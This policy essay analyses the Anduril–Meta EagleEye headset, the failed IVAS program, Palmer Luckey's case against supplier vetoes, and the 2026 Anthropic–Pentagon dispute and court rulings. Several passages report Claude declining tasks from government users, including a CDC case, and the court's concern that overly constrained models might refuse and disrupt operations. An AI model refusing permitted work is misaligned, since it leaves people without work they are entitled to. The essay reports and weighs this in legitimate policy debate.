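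Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker had criticized this kind of military use shortly before, in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They argued that commercial models are too unreliable for surveillance and targeting, that their training data contains personal information an enemy could extract, and that militaries should keep their models separate from commercial ones. Publishing a model makes the security problem worse because an enemy can study its weaknesses freely. But it also lets the military run the model on an isolated network, so that its secrets never reach the supplier. This addresses some of the security concerns but doesn't make the model more reliable.

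### The headset Anduril inherited

Meta's main project with Anduril is a headset for soldiers, and the Army's previous attempt went badly. The Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, was a set of goggles that laid maps and other digital information over a soldier's view. Microsoft won the development contract, worth about $480 million, in November 2018. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*, gives the 2018 contract's value as $22 billion, but that was the ceiling of a ten-year production deal in 2021.

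In tests reported in 2022, soldiers wearing the first version of the headset hit fewer targets, and hit them more slowly, than with their existing equipment. Some had headaches, eye strain and motion sickness. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, put the program's cost at about $1.8 billion. Nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions will go into storage. The program's cost comes to about $180,000 for each stored headset, although it also covered development and a third version.

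The Army and the GAO disagree about the third version of the IVAS goggles, of which Microsoft made about 400. The Army told Nieberg that it worked well enough but cost too much to produce in quantity. According to *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (Seck, 2026), the GAO found that it still did not adequately fix poor vision in low light or the extra weight on the helmet. Anduril announced in February 2025 that it was taking over Microsoft's contract, and Anduril's successor program uses those 400 headsets as stand-ins. If the Army is right, much of the remaining work is to make the headset cheaper, but if the GAO is right, Anduril must also persuade soldiers to prefer it to ordinary night-vision goggles.

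The successor program is called Soldier Borne Mission Command. In September 2025 the Army awarded $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to the startup Rivet to develop competing prototypes, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort* reported that the Army later added a third supplier, Elbit America.

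### What Meta agreed to, and what a soldier sees

Anduril and Meta announced their partnership on May 29, 2025. They said they would build headsets that sharpen soldiers' perception and allow "intuitive control of autonomous platforms on the battlefield", according to ASDNews' *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* (2025). That purpose is much broader than the one OpenAI announced, because soldiers may use drones to scout, defend or attack, and Meta did not limit its help to one of these.

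The companies also said that private capital had funded the effort and that components developed for consumers would save the military billions of dollars. The funding claim applies to the work up to then. Four months later, the Army was paying for prototypes from an Anduril team that includes Meta, the chipmaker Qualcomm, and the helmet maker Gentex, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril secures $159 million contract*.

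Anduril showed the resulting system, EagleEye, on October 13, 2025. It is a family of helmets, visors and glasses that can show a soldier a route, live drone video, and markers for teammates and suspected enemies, even those behind a wall. Sensors on the helmet warn of threats from the side or behind. Anduril said a soldier could use the system to send out a drone, direct a ground robot or call for artillery fire while on the move. Anduril moved the battery to the soldier's chest plate to avoid the neck pain that IVAS caused.

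Lattice supplies most of what the soldier sees beyond their own line of sight. If a drone's camera spots a vehicle two streets away, Lattice passes the record to the headset, which draws a marker in the vehicle's direction. Anduril is also building the program's wider software architecture on Lattice. Defence Industry Europe describes this architecture as the backbone of the Army's new systems, so Lattice data might also reach soldiers wearing a rival's headset.

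Such a display could improve human judgment over the use of force. A soldier who can see where the rest of the squad is should be less likely to fire on them, and one with a live drone feed can look at a house before calling for artillery. But a marker showing an enemy behind a wall is right only if the software labeled the person correctly, and the soldier cannot see through the wall to check. Errors are also harder to question under fire than at a screen in headquarters.

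Rivet wants to put even more software between soldiers and their machines. In *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, Terrill (2026) reports that Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, imagines a soldier giving orders to an AI agent, a program that works out the steps itself and commands the drones and robots. One soldier could then control many machines, which is also Luckey's aim, but would know less about what each was doing.

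### Prototypes but no fielded headset

When Anduril won the Army award, Luckey told reporters that deliveries could grow to "hundreds of units", probably in 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taps Anduril, Rivet For IVAS Follow-On*. The first prototypes were due seven months after the award, in about April 2026. In June, Nieberg wrote that Anduril had not yet produced a prototype for the program, although it was showing EagleEye at military conferences.

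Army Rangers had tried early versions by August. But Anduril said it still owned those headsets and had not formally delivered them under the contract, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The company said the display weighed about 110 grams and that it could already make thousands of systems. Rivet said in October that it had delivered its first 70 prototypes, Terrill reported.

Soldiers have worn EagleEye, but the Army has not fielded it. The Army may choose a winner and order production in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. The GAO faulted IVAS for going into production with little evidence from realistic tests, and the Army plans to collect feedback from brigades throughout the new program. Comparing soldiers' scores with EagleEye to their scores with their current goggles would provide better evidence than factory capacity, since the Army has already bought thousands of headsets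 that soldiers did not want.

### Luckey's return to Meta and the ethical objections

"I am glad to be working with Meta once again," Luckey said when the companies announced the deal, eight years after he left Facebook. Army Technology reported that he was more excited about it than about any other use of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. He has a practical reason for enthusiasm, because consumer companies have spent billions of dollars on displays and chips that a weapons company could hardly afford to develop for the Army alone. Their willingness to sell to the military therefore matters a great deal to Anduril.

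In 2018 Google decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone video, after its employees protested. Mathews (2025), in *Palmer Luckey and Mark Zuckerberg ended their bitter feud*, linked the reconciliation to Silicon Valley's new enthusiasm for military customers. The Star's *Meta and Anduril join forces on battlefield tech* (2025) discussed it alongside Zuckerberg's efforts to win over President Trump, including frequent visits and changes to Meta's content moderation. Both explanations are plausible. If the companies changed their positions more because of politics and sales than conviction, they could reverse them under a different president or a smaller defense budget.

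Critics have also objected to the headset itself. OECD's *Meta and Anduril Develop AI-Driven Combat Helmet for the US Military* (2025) classes it as an AI hazard, meaning it could plausibly cause harm but nobody has reported any. The classification is fair, but it would fit almost any new weapon that uses AI. Zuckerberg said Meta was proud to help bring its technology to American service members. That is a reason to work with the military, but it does not address the risk that a soldier's display will label something incorrectly.

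Microsoft employees made a more specific objection in February 2019, when the headset was still Microsoft's. In an open letter, they asked the company to cancel the contract, arguing that the headset would make war resemble a video game and distance soldiers from its consequences. The argument is weak when applied to a soldier in a street fight, who is in as much danger with the headset as without it. It is stronger for EagleEye, because the wearer could order an attack on people they see only as markers.

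Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Luckey's position is similar, but Nadella was explaining Microsoft's own choice, while Luckey thinks other companies should not be free to choose differently.

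## Luckey's case against company vetoes and the replies to it

Luckey made this argument most fully in early 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He objects to a supplier having the power to stop a lawful military use of its product, which could be called a company veto. Anthropic said it left military decisions to the Pentagon, so the two sides disagreed about whether the dispute involved a veto at all.

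### The dispute, and the deal OpenAI made

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and much intelligence work, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract clause that would let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to accept the clause.

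Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets it exclude a supplier's product from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. The Pentagon used two laws to do this, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

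OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*. OpenAI says its contract contains the same safeguards Anthropic wanted, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*. But the part of the contract OpenAI published allows use for all lawful purposes. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive does not require a human to approve every strike, so this limit is much looser than Anthropic's. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, which would matter if the Pentagon's rewritten directive turned out weaker.

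OpenAI later added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they might approve of one military operation and dislike another, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript that Techdirt quoted. OpenAI had accepted Luckey's principle against company vetoes but said that it had still kept Anthropic's safeguards.

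### The missile company

In a post on X, Luckey asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He then imagined a missile company whose terms forbid customers to target innocent civilians and let the company cut off access if they do. Luckey's point is that someone has to apply such a rule, even one that hardly anyone would object to as written.

Suppose the military strikes a truck carrying fuel to a militia and kills the driver. He may belong to the militia or be a civilian who needs the work. Even if he is a civilian, the target may have been the fuel. Military lawyers apply the law of war to such cases. Under the company's terms, its executives would apply their own rules. To do that properly, they would need to know what the commander knew, including classified intelligence. They would either judge without the facts or have a reason to demand that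 intelligence from the government.

Luckey also argued that a company veto could weaken a military threat before anyone fires. A president may threaten a dictator with an attack he hopes never to order. If the dictator expects the missile company to cut off the military, he has less reason to give in. The threat alone might break the company's terms, and the outcome could then depend on whether an executive likes the president.

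Luckey said that the word "defensive" raises the same problem, because a carrier group that protects an ally may look like an attacking force to the country whose coast it patrols. OpenAI's 2024 deal with Anduril faced a similar problem. Luckey concluded that AI does not change any of the argument.

Luckey is right that someone has to interpret such words, but the same is true of "lawful". Under an any-lawful-use term, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide what the law allows, often in secret, and courts seldom review their conclusions about military operations. Luckey prefers these lawyers because they answer to a president whom voters can remove. That accountability is a real advantage over a company's board, but it doesn't extend to decisions voters never hear about.

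Suppliers and customers also often disagree about contracts without the supplier deciding the outcome. In Luckey's example, the missile company can impose its reading of the contract on the military only because he gives it a cutoff.

### What a supplier can actually stop

Companies can restrict military use in several ways, and these differ a great deal in how much control they give the supplier.

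| Means | What happens if the military wants a use the supplier opposes | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell | The military buys elsewhere or does without. | Anthropic was willing to sell, and offered to help the Pentagon switch if it preferred another supplier. |
| Contract limit | The military can physically go ahead. The supplier may then sue or end the contract. | This was the form of both disputed restrictions. |
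| Refusal trained into the model | The model declines the task, even if nobody at the supplier knows about it. | Anthropic trains some refusals into Claude. |
| Remote shutdown | The supplier turns the product off during an operation. | Anthropic had no means of doing this to models on Pentagon systems. |

A private company can hold the kind of power that a remote shutdown gives Luckey's missile company. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said he refused because he did not want to be complicit in escalating the war. His refusal is close to what Luckey fears, though Musk was not overruling an American president.

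The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's military restrictions, by contrast, were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change a model or shut it down after delivery. A dictator facing an American threat would therefore have little reason to expect the Pentagon to lose Claude overnight. Anthropic could have withheld the next version, but that would have taken months to matter. Because AI models go out of date quickly, withholding updates still gives a supplier some leverage in a long war.

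Trained refusals are more troublesome for the military because they take effect immediately and nobody can argue with them. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude had declined tasks from government users more than once. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon used a separate version for national security work and tested each new model before approving it. Testing would catch many unwanted refusals, but it can't cover every prompt.

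An any-lawful-use term does not solve this either, because the model may still refuse a use that the contract gives the Pentagon the right to. That applies to OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, since both companies train their models to refuse some requests.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, made an accusation closer to Luckey's argument. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them "in real time" for permission to make an exception to a restriction. If so, Anthropic would have become the interpreter that Luckey described, during an operation. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond the restrictions themselves. An offer to grant exceptions is also more flexible than a flat ban, although the company would still decide whether to grant them.

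### Amodei's reply

Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, and he did not claim a general right to supervise the military. He defended the two restrictions on separate grounds.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are too unreliable for weapons. He has also said that fully autonomous weapons may prove necessary for national defense, so he and Luckey are closer on the principle than the dispute suggests. Luckey wants weapons to run on verifiable software, which a language model like Claude is not. By Luckey's own account of the technology, then, few engineers should want the product Anthropic was withholding to control a missile.

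The two men differ over who should decide when that changes. Aircraft makers publish limits on speed and load, and a pilot in an emergency can exceed them at his own risk. Under Anthropic's restriction, the same choice would have been a breach of contract. The Pentagon can also test a model itself, as its directive requires for any autonomous weapon. But Anthropic knows better than any customer how Claude fails, and a commander under pressure may discount a nonbinding warning.

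Amodei argues for the surveillance limit on the grounds that the law has fallen behind. US agencies can buy data on Americans' movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant. That mattered less when analysts had to read the records, because there were never enough analysts. A model can combine millions of records into a profile of each person. This could be lawful today even though no legislature decided to allow it.

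Luckey would answer that Congress should then change the law. It should, but Congress can take years, and the administration that gains the new power can veto the bill. A private restriction could protect people in the meantime, but it would rest on the judgment of a company they did not choose and cannot remove, which is Luckey's complaint.

### Many suppliers, or one that matters too much

Luckey later added the practical objection that if the Pentagon accepts one company's rules, it must accept others', and planners will have to check each operation against a "patchwork" of limits, Axios reported. This could be a serious problem in a system like Lattice, where one company's model may classify a radar contact, another's may rank the threat, and a third company's drone may attack. If the first company forbids offensive use, nobody has time to trace the classification back to it while the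 target is moving.

The military has managed conflicting limits elsewhere. NATO commanders in Afghanistan worked with national caveats, which were allied governments' restrictions on what their own troops could do. The caveats were a constant nuisance, and commanders planned around them. Luckey has shown that company restrictions burden the military, particularly when they apply to software inside a larger system, but the burden depends on how many restrictions there are and how clearly the companies write them.

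Luckey's historical example is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, which Google employees feared could lead to autonomous weapons. He said such refusals would have given Silicon Valley executives more power over foreign policy than the president, according to Angelo. Yet Google's withdrawal did not end Maven or change the Pentagon's policy. Other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work, and the program grew into one of the military's main AI systems.

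A refusal would matter more if no other company could supply the same thing. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, based his case for the government's side on this possibility. Amodei has compared the importance of advanced AI to that of nuclear weapons. Thompson argued in March that if Amodei is right, no government could let a private company control the technology on its own terms, any more than it would let one dictate how the country used its nuclear arsenal. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026), he added that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to challenge the government.

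Thompson's argument is partly a prediction about how states behave, and that prediction has held up well. As a justification, it is broader than Luckey needs because it does not depend on democracy. An unelected government would have the same motive to seize control of a powerful technology. The argument also fits poorly with what happened, since the Pentagon found two other suppliers within days.

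### Elections and the right to refuse

Luckey told the *New York Post* that people who want defense companies to restrict their customers more than the law requires want a "corporatocracy", as Angelo reported. He said that he sells to whomever the US government tells him he can. But an export license only allows Anduril to supply a country; it doesn't require it to.

Some critics reply that an election does not make everything the winner does democratic. Voters choose a president, but the constitution limits him through courts, a legislature and private rights, including the right to turn down a contract. If Congress thinks a product is too important to leave to its maker, it can pass a law compelling the sale. It has partly done so in the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use. It is doubtful that the act could force a company to drop its contract terms. Still, using it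 would have been more democratic than treating a refusal as disloyalty, because Congress wrote the act for cases where the country needs a product.

Others on the government's side accept a company's right to refuse government work. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier that takes the business and keeps control over lawful uses of its product. His position is narrower than Luckey's and easier to defend.

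Luckey is also an unelected contractor with influence over the military. He co-leads the Pentagon's Project Meridian while his company sells it weapons, and he has hosted fundraising events for Trump. He could answer that officials gave him the role and can take it away, and that giving advice is different from blocking an order. That is a real difference, but the worry about private power remains. Anthropic stated its two restrictions in public, where voters and Congress could object to them, while advice inside the Pentagon is harder to see. Luckey's company also stands to gain if the Pentagon avoids suppliers who set limits. His argument may still be right, but these are reasons to check it against other people's.

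### Ending a contract and punishing a company

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy before leaving the White House, thought the Pentagon could reasonably reject Anthropic's terms and cancel its contract. But he regarded what came next as an attempt to destroy a company for refusing a deal. He later joined a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

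Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, made the same distinction in March, in the text posted as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Trump's and Hegseth's orders would have covered uses of Claude that could not interfere with a military operation. Trump's would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website, and Hegseth's would have barred a company from defense work because its customer service chatbot ran on Claude.

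Luckey told Axios that he would have responded more forcefully than the Pentagon did, but his argument doesn't support this. A company loses its veto as soon as the Pentagon stops depending on its product, and cancelling the contract achieves most of that. The Pentagon had a fair reason to go somewhat further, because contractors had built Claude into systems they made for it. Luckey's reasoning supports removing Claude from those systems, but not banning it from an arts agency.

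In the same interview he conceded that somebody "probably could have gotten something equivalent to those policies" by handling the talks better and not annoying the wrong people. This is hard to reconcile with his post on X, because tact should make no difference if every such restriction hands military decisions to executives. If a more agreeable company could have had equivalent terms, then the Pentagon could accept them, and the dispute was at least partly about how the talks were handled. Luckey said that the Pentagon had still won because the chain of command, rather than a company, remained responsible for the use of force. That would also have been true under Anthropic's contract, which gave the company no power to order or halt a strike.

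### Two rulings on two laws

On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin set aside the designation under the older of the two laws. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it. She found that Anthropic did not meet the definition and that the government had illegally retaliated against it for criticizing the administration. Her evidence included an email about a new draft contract that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth's formal finding. He wrote "I think we are very close here", which officials would not normally say to a company they considered a saboteur. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers.

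The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. It was reviewing the second designation, made under a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its function, among other things. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation requires no bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

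Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also relied on a disputed episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority feared "overly constrained" models could shut down and cause operations to fail. The majority rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

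Much of this resembles Luckey's view. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority wrote that in our republic the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. But the reasoning about new versions would apply to every AI company that trains its models to refuse anything. The law requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but the majority let him make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude, which leaves suppliers with little protection.

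Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers deliberate subversion and deception. Anthropic had written its restrictions into a contract and defended them openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading seems better, since an honest refusal has little in common with the other acts on the list.

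On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on November 20, predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's ruling does not lift the second designation, which remains in force unless a court sets it aside.
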